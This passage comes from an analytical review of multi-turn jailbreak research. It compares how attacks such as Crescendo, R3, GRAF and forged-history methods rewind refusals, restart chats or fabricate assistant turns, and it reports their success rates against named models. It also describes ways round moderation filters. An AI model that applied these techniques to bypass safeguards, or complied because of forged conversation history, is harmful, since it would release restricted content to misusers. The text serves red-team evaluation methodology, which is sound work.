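It is less certain how two other attacks, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, handle conversation history. ActorAttack plans a chain of questions in advance, and X-Teaming divides the work among several cooperating models. Novikova and colleagues write that both, like GOAT, leave refused exchanges in the target model's context. In their experiments, they allowed ActorAttack 20 turns, and they mention rewinding only for two other methods. This is good evidence of how they ran ActorAttack, but their description of the original versions of both attacks is second-hand.

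The distinction is easy to lose because a method can "refine" a refused prompt in two ways. Suppose the bookshop model refuses $q_2$ and the attacker writes a better version, $q_2'$. If the program appends $q_2'$, the target model receives $q_1$, $r_1$, $q_2$, $r_2$, $q_2'$, including the refusal $r_2$. If the program replaces $q_2$ with $q_2'$, the model receives only $q_1$, $r_1$, $q_2'$, and the attacker has rewound the conversation, even if the paper uses another term. A prose description often fits both cases. The list of messages sent to the target model shows which one occurred, so papers that claim to keep refusals should include that list or the code that builds it.

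### Edit buttons, new chats and monitored accounts

After a refusal, a real attacker can edit the refused message or open a new chat, as Russinovich and colleagues did. If a product has a regenerate button, the user can also get another sample without typing anything. Scale AI's testers, working in an interface meant to resemble a chat product, forked and restarted conversations too. A test that allows only one conversation and keeps every refusal in the history may therefore understate what an ordinary user of the same product could do.

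Defenders of the rule can reply that the provider may keep a record of a message even after an edit removes it from the model's context. If the provider counts refused requests across an account and slows down or suspends accounts with too many, every retry risks a penalty, and it becomes unrealistic to assume that an attacker can keep trying indefinitely.

The reply is plausible, but its support consists mostly of proposals. Novikova and colleagues suggest that providers keep records of refused and abandoned exchanges and make them available to the model or to a monitor. Salmani and Lewis suggest detecting repeated pursuit of the same harmful goal, and Li and colleagues mention rate limits as something future defenses could explore. None of them tests whether these measures would stop an attacker or how many attempts they would allow. Anthropic's measures against distillation show that a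 provider may ban accounts for one kind of abuse, but not how many refused requests a jailbreaker could make before being banned. CYGNET's chat site did penalize users by ending the conversation, though this does little if they can immediately open another.

Even if monitoring is effective, it is a better reason to limit the total number of attempts than to keep refusals in the history. GOAT follows the messages-only rule in each of its ten conversations, but across them it could send 50 suspicious messages from one account. An attacker who rewinds once and then succeeds would break the rule but might never trigger the monitoring.

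## Attackers who can take back a message or start again

Some researchers would allow rewinds and restarts but no forged replies. Every remaining reply is then the target model's own, and as long as the attacker cuts only from the end of the history, someone who could only send messages might have reached the same conversation by luck. Rewinding makes such conversations easier to reach, whereas forging a reply or replacing a refusal with a harmless reply can create conversations that the model couldn't have produced.

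Another argument is that ordinary users can also rewind a conversation. Russinovich and colleagues compare the rewinds in their automated attack to editing a question or regenerating a reply in ChatGPT. They made this comparison in 2024, so a tester who relies on it should check that ChatGPT still offers both options.

### Crescendo

In Crescendo, an attack by Russinovich and colleagues, the attacker begins with a harmless question related to the goal and asks for a little more each time, referring back to what the model has just written. The attacker rarely has to state the harmful request, because the subject is already in the model's own text.

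They measured this effect on Llama 2 70B with a mild goal, a paragraph containing a swear word. After two questions about the history of swearing, the model was 99.9% likely to comply with a request that referred to the word only indirectly. Without the first question, the likelihood was 17.3%. When the final request mentioned the word explicitly, the likelihood fell below 1%, even after both questions. These figures are estimates based on how likely the reply was to begin with "Sure" or with "I", which usually opened a refusal.

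A tool called Crescendomation automates the attack, with GPT-4 as the attacker. Each round works as follows:

1. The attacker model writes a question. It works from a record of its earlier questions, summaries of the replies, and a judge's assessment of how far each reply went toward the goal.
2. The tool adds the question to the target model's history and requests a reply.
3. A judge model checks whether the reply is a refusal or whether a content filter stepped in.
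4. If so, the tool deletes the question from the target model's history and leaves out the reply. The question stays in the attacker's record, marked as refused or filtered, and the attacker model tries a different one.
5. Otherwise, the reply joins the history and the judge assesses it.

The tool rewinds at most ten times per conversation. According to the published algorithm, any further refusals stay in the history.

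The original results are for models from 2023 and 2024. Russinovich and colleagues ran ten Crescendo conversations for each of 50 tasks from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Against GPT-4, 56.2% of the conversations succeeded, and 98% of the tasks had at least one success. Against Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. On 100 tasks from HarmBench, Crescendo succeeded in 63.2% of its conversations with GPT-4 and on 91% of the tasks. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented examples of a model complying, succeeded in 38.9% of attempts and on 70% of the tasks.

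In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reran Crescendo on 159 HarmBench goals. It succeeded on 74% to 79% of them against GPT-4o, depending on the budget, but on about 24% to 25% against GPT-5.

Russinovich and colleagues measured how much rewinds contributed by testing limits of 0, 5 and 10 on GPT-4 across 15 tasks. The effect depended on the task. Without rewinds, the attack produced one piece of political misinformation every time but had difficulty producing an extremist manifesto. Doubling the rounds from 10 to 20 only partly made up for the lack of rewinds. On some tasks, a refusal left in the history seems to hinder the attack in a way that extra messages can't fully offset.

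### R3 and what the attacker remembers

R3, the attack that Novikova and colleagues published in October 2026 as *Reject, Remember, Retry*, deletes much more than refusals. A judge model scores each exchange for risk from 0 to 100, and R3 keeps an exchange only if it scores higher than every exchange kept before it. If five attempts in a row score 10, 30, 25, 30 and 45, R3 keeps the first, second and fifth. It deletes the third and fourth even if the model didn't refuse, in which case Crescendo would have kept them.

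This rule stops applying after ten retries, and the attack then accepts every turn whatever its score. Depending on the target model, between 68% and 94% of conversations with more than one turn used up their retries. R3 rejected about half of all attempts. Only 15% to 21% of rejections were followed directly by an accepted turn, so the attacker often needed several tries to get past the same point.

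The risk score predicted success only roughly. On HarmBench, later success was two to five times as likely after a reply scored above 20, but still higher scores added little. A high score could also stall the attack. If a reply scores 90 without achieving the goal, R3 rejects almost every later attempt for failing to beat that score, until its retries run out. Conversations that reached a score of 80 to 100 without succeeding went on to succeed 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score was between 40 and 60.

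Most of what R3's score contributed was a sign of whether the model had begun to engage with the request, and a person can usually tell that by reading the replies. This weakens one possible complaint, that the test is unrealistic because it gives the attacker feedback from an automatic evaluator. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), which presents another automated multi-turn attack, describes such feedback as part of its test setup, not something a real attacker would ordinarily have.

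Novikova and colleagues compared R3 with their own versions of Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack, allowing each at most 20 target queries per run, including rewound ones. On 90 HarmBench goals, with GPT-4o as the target, R3 succeeded on 24.4% in a single run. No other attack succeeded on more than 15.6% in five runs, which allowed up to 100 queries per goal. R3's single run also beat the others' five runs on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, so a larger number of attempts can't explain its lead on those two models or GPT-4o. It did not beat their five runs on Llama 3 8B or the two Claude models.

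All six target models in the comparison are old. The newest Claude model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of the six is from the GPT-5 family. Novikova and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that testing the latest models would have cost too much.

The other weakness is the Crescendo baseline. Novikova and colleagues write that Crescendo's attacker sees the same shortened history as the target model, and so loses track of what failed. The Crescendo paper says that the attacker's record keeps refused questions and marks them as refused. If the reimplementation worked as Novikova and colleagues describe, R3 was compared with an attacker that lacked the original's memory of refusals. That version's success rate was at most 12.2% in five runs against GPT-4o on HarmBench, far below the 74% or more that Zhang and colleagues found for the same target. The missing memory may not be the cause,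 because the two teams used different judges and different selections of goals. Still, a lead over this baseline is weak evidence of how R3 compares with the original Crescendo.

The ablation, which removes one part of R3 at a time, avoids this problem because it compares R3 only with itself.

| Can the attacker rewind? | What it keeps about failed attempts | ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Compact notes (the full attack) | 51.1% |
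| Yes | The judge's explanation of each failure | 48.3% |
| Yes | Nothing | 36.1% |
| No | Compact notes | 35.6% |

Novikova and colleagues attribute most of R3's gain to remembering rejected turns. Among attackers that can rewind, memory raises the rate from 36.1% to 48.3% or 51.1%. But rewinding added about as much, roughly 15 points, since an attacker with the same notes and no rewinds reached 35.6% (last row). Memory and rewinding each seem to need the other, and the ablation can't show what either adds alone because no version lacked both.

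The comparison between the first and last rows matters more for deciding what a test should allow, because a test's rules can allow or forbid rewinding but can't make a human attacker forget a deleted exchange.

The averages come from only two equally weighted experiments, one with Llama 3 8B on 15 goals and one with GPT-4o on 90. A single goal in the smaller experiment therefore moves the average by 3.3 points, more than the gap between the top two rows. The 15-point gaps are harder to dismiss, but results from two old models are weak evidence for a general claim.

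### Returning to a chosen turn

Crescendo and R3 remove only the exchange that has just failed. They keep any exchange they have accepted, even if it later turns out not to help the attack. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can go back further. If a conversation runs for eight turns without producing a severe violation, a model reviews it, picks an earlier turn to return to, diagnoses what went wrong afterward and writes a new plan. The attack can retry up to three times.

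During the conversation, the attacker estimates two quantities after every turn $i$, both between 0 and 1: its progress toward the goal, $p_i$, and how cooperative the target model is, $c_i$. The turn to return to is

$$t^* = \arg\max_i \; p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i \ge \epsilon$$

which means the turn with the most progress among those where cooperativeness was at least $\epsilon$. Suppose progress after the first three turns was 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, while cooperativeness was 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack goes back to turn 2, because by turn 3 the model had become too guarded. Rahman and colleagues don't compute this formula. They use it to guide the written instructions for the model that makes the choice.

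The experiments covered nine target models, each with a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests. On average, the new attack succeeded on 70.6% of goals, compared with 60.8% for GALA, an earlier attack that starts from scratch after a failure. One of the targets, GPT-5.5, is much newer than any model in the R3 experiments. Against GPT-5.5, the new attack's success rate was 61% on JailbreakBench, compared with 55% for GALA, and 60% on HarmBench, compared with 58%. The HarmBench difference is smaller than the judge's estimated error of about 2.5 points.

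In the ablation, most of the increase in success rate came from a different feature, a library of tactics that the attacker extends after each run. Returning to a promising earlier turn mainly increased the number of successes per hour, so in this setup it mostly saved time compared with starting again.

The attack may not actually rewind the conversation. According to the paper's text, it resumes from the chosen turn, but the published pseudocode empties the history at the start of every retry. In the paper's example of a successful recovery, the second attempt also starts at turn 1. If the program follows the pseudocode, the attacker learns from the old conversation but opens a new one instead of continuing it. Removing the edit button from a chat product would stop an attack that rewinds but not one that restarts.

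### Restarts as a separate permission

An attacker who restarts loses the progress made so far. Zhang and colleagues treat retrying and restarting as separate actions in their framework, and one of their settings allows up to three retries per turn but no restart after a failure.

Letting an attacker take back messages can raise the success rate far more than letting them start again. Suppose an attack needs the target model to answer five messages in a row, and the model refuses each message half the time, whatever happened before. The chance of getting all five answered without a refusal is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If the attacker abandons each conversation at the first refusal and may restart ten times, the chance that one conversation succeeds is about 29%. If the attacker may instead take back a refused message and try again, up to ten times in total, the chance is about 94%, because a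 refusal means repeating only that message and not the whole conversation. Real refusals aren't independent like this. Still, the two rules can give very different results, and a test description that includes only the phrase "ten retries allowed" could mean either one.

Restarts can still raise success rates considerably. R3's rate against GPT-4o on HarmBench rose from 24.4% with one run to 42.2% with five.

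Tests also differ in whether the attacker keeps any information after a restart. Crescendomation clears the attacker's record along with the target model's history, so its ten runs are independent. In the attack by Rahman and colleagues, the library of tactics carries over between runs and between goals. A human attacker would also remember earlier conversations, so an ASR@k from independent runs may understate what a person could do with $k$ chats. A report should state what the attacker carried over.

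Other researchers have split one harmful goal across isolated sessions. Each new session is a step in the attack, and the full goal stays hidden from moderation systems that check sessions separately.

### What a surviving transcript leaves out

The main objection to allowing rewinds is that the final transcript leaves out the failed attempts. In the five-message example, one attacker might succeed without rewinding and another only after ten rewinds, but both transcripts would show five requests and five compliant replies. A reader would conclude that the model complied easily both times, even though it refused ten of the second attacker's fifteen requests.

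The same happens in real experiments. R3 rejected about half of its attempts, and none of those exchanges appears in the final conversation. The deleted replies include cooperative ones that didn't raise the score, as well as refusals. But the exchanges R3 keeps are the ones that came closest to the goal, so the model appears to have moved steadily toward compliance.

Restarts also hide failures. Russinovich and colleagues report the fewest turns Crescendo needed for each task, which ranged from one to seven for GPT-4. Each minimum comes from the quickest success among ten conversations, and a reader who sees only that conversation doesn't learn how the other nine went.

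The selection could also mislead developers who train on the results. Russinovich and colleagues suggest using conversations from Crescendomation to make models more resistant. If a developer saved only the surviving conversations, the data would leave out most of the refusals, which are the behavior the training should reinforce.

Defenders of rewinding can reply that the problem lies in the reporting. A tester can publish the number of target queries and a log of every message, every reply and every point where the attacker cut the history. In the example, the log would show five queries and no refusals for the first attacker, and fifteen queries and ten refusals for the second. Keeping this log takes little extra work, because the testing program has to process these messages anyway.

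Russinovich and colleagues counted refusals by model and task, and found that Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 generally refused more often than the other models. One of their ChatGPT screenshots shows the counter "3/3" beside a message, which suggests that the message had two earlier versions. Novikova and colleagues recommend that every report on multi-turn attacks state its query budget, rewinding policy and choice of judge.

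The reply is convincing about hidden failures, because a full log distinguishes a model that refused ten times from one that never refused. But the log can't show how the model would have continued if its refusals had stayed in the history, because the attacker removed them before sending the next message. To find that out, a tester has to run the attack again with rewinds switched off, as Novikova and colleagues did in their ablation.

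## Attackers who can write the model's earlier replies

An attacker who can write the history doesn't have to steer the target model over several turns. In the bookshop example, the customer could send a conversation in which the model has already discussed the suspects and offered to name the murderer. The customer would then add a new message accepting the offer, which is the only message the model has to answer.

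The case for allowing forged replies in a test is that any customer with an API key can send one if the service lets callers supply the conversation history. The request looks much like one with a genuine reply. A test that forbids forged replies therefore leaves out an attacker who needs no special access, and a developer who relies on that test may overestimate how well the model resists misuse.

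Forging also takes few requests to the target model. In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) had an uncensored model write the earlier exchange and the closing question before they contacted any target model, then sent everything as one request. They could reuse the same conversation against several models. A provider that watches for accounts with many refused requests would see at most one refusal per forged conversation, however many turns it contains.

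This argument covers API callers and people who run a model on their own machine, but it doesn't obviously cover the bookshop's customers, who can only type into a box while the shop's software keeps the message list. Two research teams claim that typing can be enough to forge the model's earlier replies.

### The Context Compliance Attack experiment

Russinovich and Salem tested their Context Compliance Attack on 18 models in March 2025, with 11 tasks for each model. They put the forged reply in a real assistant turn. They ran each task five times, counted a task as a success if any run produced the restricted content, and checked the outputs by hand.

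The two Llama 2 models resisted all 11 tasks. Each of the other 16 models complied with at least some tasks, and several complied with all of them. OpenAI's o1 was among the more resistant and resisted five. Most successful attacks worked on the first run, but getting an explicit sexual scene took up to five runs on some models. Counting an attack as successful if any of five runs works raises the success rate, since an attack that works 20% of the time has about a 67% chance of working at least once in five independent runs.

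The paper reports no control condition in which the models received the same requests without the forged reply. This is a serious gap because the tasks range from a recipe for ricin to a rant about inflation full of swearing and a description of a fight. Some of the models might write the last two when asked directly, in which case the forged reply contributed nothing. The missing control also makes Llama 2's resistance hard to interpret. It could be specific to forged history, or it could reflect the general readiness to refuse that Russinovich and colleagues noticed in Llama 2 70B when they tested Crescendo.

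The result is still useful to a security team because it shows that one short invented exchange was enough to get restricted content from most of these models, and an attacker doesn't care which part of the request made the model comply. But the experiment doesn't show how much the forgery added.

### Comparisons with and without the forged reply

Miao and colleagues come closer to measuring that. In their attack, the uncensored model disguises the harmful request, for example as academic research or fiction. It then answers the disguised request and writes a follow-up question. The attack puts this answer in a real assistant turn, and the target model replies to the follow-up.

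The attack has two versions. In the first, the forged reply is a full harmful answer and the follow-up asks for something different, such as another method. In the second, the forged reply is only an outline and the follow-up asks for the details. With up to three forged conversations per goal, the first version succeeded on 94.8% of HarmBench goals and the second on 89.1%, averaged over eight models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

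The next table shows what happened when Miao and colleagues used one conversation per goal and changed parts of it.

| What the target model received | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Disguised request, full forged answer, follow-up | 78.7% |
| Disguised request, forged outline, follow-up | 73.3% |
| Original request, full forged answer, follow-up | 57.2% |
| Disguised request only | 48.5% |
| Disguised request, one forged sentence of agreement, follow-up | 40.5% |
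| Original request, forged outline, follow-up | 29.9% |

The forged answer and the follow-up question together add about 30 points (78.7% with both, 48.5% with neither). Testing them separately would be awkward, because the follow-up asks for another method and makes little sense if the conversation doesn't contain a first one.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the forged reply is the main reason the attack works, partly because the original request with a full forged answer succeeded more often on average (57.2%) than the disguised request alone (48.5%). For GPT-4.1, however, the wording of the request mattered more than the history. It complied with 51.0% of the disguised requests with no forged reply, but with only 20.0% of the original requests with a full forged answer.

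A forged reply containing only one sentence of agreement did worse than no forged reply, so any benefit from the longer replies must come from their content.

A success also means something different in the two versions. An attacker who forges a full answer already has a harmful answer and gets a second one. Miao and colleagues argue that this is realistic if the first method is unusable. They also compared the wording of GPT-4o's replies with the forged text and found limited overlap, which rules out simple copying but doesn't show that the replies contained new information. The outline version's success rate was only about five points lower, and it is better evidence of a gain for the attacker because the target model has to fill in the missing details.

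### Typing a fake history into one message

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can send only one user message and doesn't know which markers the target model uses. The attacker writes an invented dialogue in that message, separating its parts with made-up role labels and punctuation. A search program, helped by a language model, looks for labels that work.

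To score a set of labels, the program starts a genuine conversation, adds a message containing an invented exchange, and asks the target model to repeat its most recent reply. If the model repeats the invented reply, the imitation has worked. The best labels succeeded on 98% of the test conversations with GPT-3.5 and 92% with Llama 3 8B. These rates somewhat overstate how well the labels work, because Wei and colleagues first removed conversations on which a model failed even with its own markers.

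They then took three existing attacks and added, in the user text, invented replies that accept the user's request. One attack commands the model to ignore its instructions, one is a well-known role-play prompt, and one replaces sensitive words with placeholders.

| Existing attack | Target model | ASR alone | ASR with invented acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore instructions | Vicuna 7B | 2% | 66% |
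| Command to ignore instructions | Llama 3 8B | 1% | 1% |
| Command to ignore instructions | Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 2% |
| Role-play prompt | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 80% |
| Role-play prompt | Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% |
| Placeholders | Llama 2 13B | 68% | 93% |
| Placeholders | Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 75% |

The effect varied widely between models. On Vicuna 7B, an early open-weight model, the invented acceptance turned a nearly useless attack into a strong one. On the Llama and Gemma models, it mostly strengthened attacks that already worked and didn't make any failing attack succeed. Adding invented examples of harmful answers could also make the attack less effective. On Vicuna, the success rate fell from 66% to 37%, perhaps because the examples provoked refusals.

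An attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, a measure that can badly overcount. The overcount seems limited here, because when Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 check the replies for harmful content, the success rates were at most 15 points lower.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cover both kinds of access in *Dialogue Injection Attack*. If an API allows it, they put forged replies in real assistant turns. For a chat product, they propose typing the model's own markers into a user message, so the model receives the same text it would after a genuine exchange. An attacker who doesn't know the markers can test two published formats against each other. On three open-weight models, this test identified the right one about 90% of the time within ten queries.

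The typed version works only if the service passes the markers on to the model, and Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI often did not. An attack on GPT-3.5 that used OpenAI's own markers succeeded 61% of the time, and most of the failures were requests that OpenAI rejected after detecting the markers. Made-up labels got around this filter. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues report success rates from a real chat website. Both teams ran their attacks through APIs, and Wei and colleagues simulated a chat website by changing only a single user message.

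Meng and colleagues tested two forged conversations. In the first, the forged reply is the opening of a harmful answer, and the attacker asks the model to continue. This moves a prefill into an earlier turn, so an API that rejects prefills can still accept it. With one request per goal, this attack succeeded on 57.1% of goals against Llama 3 8B but on none against the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B. Meng and colleagues suspect that Meta had already trained the newer model against such attacks. The second conversation gives the model a word-replacement task to finish before it answers, so the harmful part comes later in the reply. This attack succeeded on 65.4% of goals against Llama 3.1 8B and 52.8% against GPT-4o.

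These rates don't isolate the effect of forged replies either. Meng and colleagues removed parts of the conversation one at a time, but they never tested the request with no forged conversation. They also replaced the system message, which requires a separate permission from writing the model's replies. Against Llama 3 8B, leaving out the new system message cut the first attack's success rate from 57.1% to 1.0%. Leaving out the invented exchanges in which the model promises never to refuse cut it only to 36.5%. A report on a test that allows forged replies should therefore state whether the attacker may also write the system message.

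Forged history can also hide an attack from a filter. OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful text, stopped none of the first attack's successful prompts against Gemma 2 9B. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the last message, which only asks the model to improve its previous reply. If they are right, a filter needs to read the earlier turns as well as the newest message.

### From many-shot jailbreaking to ContextualJailbreak

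Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues published in 2024, also relies on invented dialogue. The attacker writes a long series of exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and adds a new harmful question at the end for the model to answer. Miao and colleagues describe the invented dialogue as user text with a label before each message.

The attack seems to have become less effective. In the Crescendo experiments, it succeeded on 70% of tasks against GPT-4. Miao and colleagues used it as a baseline and measured an average success rate of 6.7% across eight models, including 3.0% on GPT-4o and 0% on GPT-4.1. The two experiments used different goals and judges, so the difference between their results isn't a reliable measure of the decline. Miao and colleagues think long lists of openly harmful examples are more likely to trigger safety filters than a short, mild exchange.

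*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a conversation that jailbreaks the target model. An attacker model writes a complete dialogue, usually with a system message and several alternating turns, and sends it to the target model in one API call, with the invented replies as assistant turns. A judge scores the target model's answer from 0 to 5, where 4 means nearly complete harmful instructions and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The attacker model uses earlier dialogues and their scores to write a new one, for up to 100 attempts per goal.

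In the paper, "ASR@4" refers to scores of at least 4 and "ASR@5" to scores of exactly 5. The 4 and 5 are score thresholds, although the k in ASR@k usually means the number of runs.

On 50 HarmBench goals, the search reached a score of at least 4 for every goal on three open-weight models and for 90% of goals on the fourth, gpt-oss-120B. When limited to ten attempts per goal, it reached that score for only 40% of goals on gpt-oss-120B. That model was also the main judge, so it scored its own replies.

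Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues then took 40 dialogues that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to five commercial models.

| Target model | Dialogues scoring at least 4 | Dialogues scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

Apart from GPT-4o mini, these models are newer than those in the 2024 and 2025 papers, and each received every dialogue only once. But the comparison includes no direct requests to the commercial models, the same gap as in the Context Compliance Attack experiment. Also, the 40 dialogues were chosen because they had succeeded on another model, so the rates don't measure how well an average forged conversation works.

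Even under the widest rule, a test with forged history can distinguish between models by how well they resist it. The two Claude models refused outright in 26 and 25 of the 40 conversations, although the invented assistant turns had been cooperative. The spread between models counters the complaint that an attacker with so much control would always win, making the test uninformative.

### What Anthropic reports about prefills

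Anthropic still measures how its models respond to prefills, although its API has rejected them since Claude 4.6. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document that reports safety tests, Anthropic says that the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but with "a few minor regressions" in its susceptibility to prefills and harmful system prompts.

The result supports giving attackers wide permissions in tests. Sonnet 5 handled misuse better in general but got slightly worse when someone else wrote the beginning of its reply. A test in which the attacker can only send messages could not have detected this decline.

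A prefill result on Sonnet 5 is weaker evidence of what customers can do, because the published API rule stops them from prefilling the model. The rule also covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the subjects of Anthropic's *System Card* (9 June 2026). Anthropic can still prefill these models because it runs them, and so could anyone who obtained the weights. A prefill result is also a poor substitute for a test of forged earlier turns, because the model can still refuse after those turns.

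### Whether a forged conversation is a multi-turn attack

Some of these attacks could fit into an ordinary chat box, and others need an interface that accepts assistant turns.

| Attack | Where the invented dialogue is | Can a user of a chat product send it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | User text | Yes, if the message limit allows |
| Chat history tampering | User text | Yes |
| Context Compliance Attack | Real assistant turns | Not in this form |
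| Dialogue Injection | Real assistant turns, or typed markers | Only with typed markers that the service lets through |
| Response Attack | Real assistant turns | Only if rewritten as one message |
| ContextualJailbreak | Real assistant turns | Only if rewritten as one message |

A critic can object that none of these is a multi-turn attack, because the target model answers only one query, the attacker never reacts to a reply, and the earlier turns are just a long prompt. If the bookshop's customer invents ten exchanges, the model had no chance to refuse in any of them, so counting this as an eleven-turn attack would wrongly suggest that the model faced repeated attempts.

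Defenders of forging can reply that the model processes the prompt as a conversation. If a forged reply is in a real assistant turn, the template produces the same text as it would if the model had written that reply. A model that is safe in conversation should be safe with that text too.

Some of Wei and colleagues' results support the reply. They compared their invented history with a prompt that used the same role names and messages but openly told the model to continue a conversation supplied by the user. Presenting the text as real history raised the success rate on two old models, from 39% to 91% on ChatGLM2 6B and from 53% to 72.5% on Vicuna 7B, but lowered it from 82% to 73% on a third, InternLM 7B.

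Two later experiments compared real assistant turns with the same content in one user message and got conflicting results. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that, averaged over four open-weight models, 9% of goals reached a score of 5 with the direct request, 29% with the dialogue in one message, and 90% with alternating turns. Miao and colleagues found almost no difference. Their average was 78.7% with real turns, 74.6% in one message with role labels, and 74.8% in one message without labels.

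The way the dialogues were chosen may explain much of this. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' search favored dialogues that did well as alternating turns. If they reused those dialogues for the comparison, as the nearly identical success rates suggest, the single-message version used text selected for the other format. Miao and colleagues' dialogues were written without feedback from the target model, so neither format had that advantage. *ContextualJailbreak* also reports that direct requests to gpt-oss-120B scored at least 4 on 0% of goals in one comparison and 48% in another, without explaining the difference.

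Miao and colleagues' comparison is therefore the more convincing of the two on this point, though its models are older. It weakens the reply, because an attack that works nearly as well without role labels doesn't seem to depend on the model treating the text as a conversation. It also weakens the messages-only rule. If a user can paste the invented exchange into one message and lose only four points, forbidding forged assistant turns does little to limit the attacker unless the test also restricts what a user message may contain.

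The target model receives a forged history as a conversation, but the attacker sends it as a single query. A result from forged turns is a valid finding about how the model continues a given history, and a report can state it as one target query with a given number of forged turns. The report should also include the attempts made to find the forged conversation. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent each of their 40 dialogues to GPT-5 in one query, but found them through a search that allowed up to 100 attempts per goal on another model.

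## How earlier replies affect later ones

The disagreement over what a test should allow rests partly on how much the attacker's success rate depends on whether a refusal is kept in the history, deleted or replaced with a harmless reply. If all three histories led to similar success rates, the choice of rules would hardly affect the result. If a refusal makes the next one much more likely, a test that deletes it is far easier for the attacker.

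R3 estimated in an ablation that rewinding added about 15 points on two older models. Other researchers have replaced refusals, cleaned up answers, or rerun finished conversations with parts changed or removed.

### Replacing and cleaning replies during an attack

The most direct test of refusal replacement is a side experiment in *Jigsaw Puzzles* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024). Their attack cuts a harmful question into fragments that look harmless on their own and sends one per message. The first message tells the target model to wait for a start signal, then join the fragments and answer. Sometimes a model refused after the last fragment but before the signal. In the experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced that refusal with an invented reply that invited the signal, then sent the signal.

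They tried 189 questions five times each and averaged the results over three runs of the whole experiment. The judge was Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of the classifier that Salmani and Lewis used.

| Target model | Successful attempts, no replacement | Successful attempts, early refusals replaced | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.7% | 54.5% | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9% | 86.8% | −0.1 |
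| GPT-4 | 93.7% | 95.7% | +2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8% | 86.3% | +19.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 |

Yang and colleagues describe this as a slight improvement across all models, although they highlight GPT-4o's larger gain. In a variant that sent each sensitive word whole instead of splitting it in two, replacement raised GPT-4o's rate even more, from 54.7% to 83.7%.

These averages include attempts with no early refusal to replace, and the paper doesn't give the number of replacements. GPT-4o must have refused early in at least roughly a fifth of its attempts, since a replacement can affect only the attempt it is used in. The other four models may have refused early less often, or an early refusal may have made little difference to them. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the ordinary attack still sent the start signal after an early refusal. If it stopped there, part of GPT-4o's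 gain came from continuing the attack rather than from hiding the refusal.

The experiment is one of the paper's follow-up analyses and is meant to make the model complete the interaction. It also changes what the attacker is allowed to do to the conversation history, because the ordinary attack only sends messages and this version forges a reply. The paper's main result, success on an average of 93.8% of questions within five attempts, comes from the ordinary attack, without the forged reply.

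Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the absence of a refusal isn't enough to make a model comply. They supplied the whole exchange at once, using typical replies from earlier runs and the same kind of invented last reply. GPT-4o complied in only 17.6% of attempts, compared with 86.3% when the attack had replaced early refusals in a live conversation, although neither history contained a refusal at that step. The format may explain the gap, because they describe this version as a simulation within a single-turn input and don't specify whether the replies were in real assistant turns.

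The GRAF attack changes the history more often. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, plan a series of questions and revise the remaining ones after each answer. Their "active fabrication" combines rewinding and editing. If the model still refuses a question after several rewordings, GRAF discards the exchange. If the model answers, GRAF removes the warnings from the answer and rewrites the rest.

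They tested the parts of the attack on 50 HarmBench goals and six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Averaged over the models, fabrication raised the success rate from 58.0% to 64.0% when the plan stayed fixed, and from 75.7% to 81.3% when GRAF revised it. The results for individual models varied more. Fabrication lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate by 2 points, or one goal, with the fixed plan and raised it by 14 points with the revised one.

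Tang and colleagues always switched the rewind and the edit on or off together, so the gain of about 6 points on 50 goals could come from either. On the full set of goals, GRAF succeeded on 82.1% on average, compared with 66.3% for ActorAttack, which doesn't change the model's answers. If the gain holds for the full set, more than a third of GRAF's lead comes from rewinding and editing.

STAR replaces refusals throughout the conversation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, present it as a diagnostic tool and not as an attack, though it works like one. A helper model softens the harmful request, invents an expert persona and leads a conversation of up to seven exchanges. A judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance, which ends the conversation as a success). For the other scores, the history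 grows as follows:

$$H_t = \begin{cases} H_{t-1} \text{ plus } (q_t, r_t) & \text{if the score is 3 or 4} \\ H_{t-1} \text{ plus } (q_t, \hat{r}_t) & \text{if the score is 1 or 2} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is a harmless substitute for the model's real reply $r_t$. A score of 2 covers replies that only warn the user or stay general, so STAR replaces cautious answers as well as refusals.

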